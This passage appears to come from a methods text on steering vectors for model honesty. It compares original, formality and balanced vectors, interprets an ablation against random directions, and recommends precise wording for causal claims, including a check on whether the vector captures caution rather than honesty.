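The original vector raises honesty the most on average, but it makes the model less honest about faults and in the sales role-play. The formality vector has almost the same effects, so style probably accounts for most of the original effect. The balanced vector has a smaller average effect but raises honesty in all three conditions.

Suppose also that removing the balanced direction lowers honesty by one point, no more than removing random directions that carry as much variation. The researcher then has no evidence that the model normally relies on the balanced direction, though other components may have compensated.

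Researchers should replace "This direction causes honesty" with "adding the balanced vector at this layer raised the share of honest answers by 5 to 7 percentage points on three kinds of prompt". The vector might still represent caution instead of honesty if the honest training answers contained more hedges than the dishonest ones. Testing this would require confident honest answers and hedged dishonest ones.
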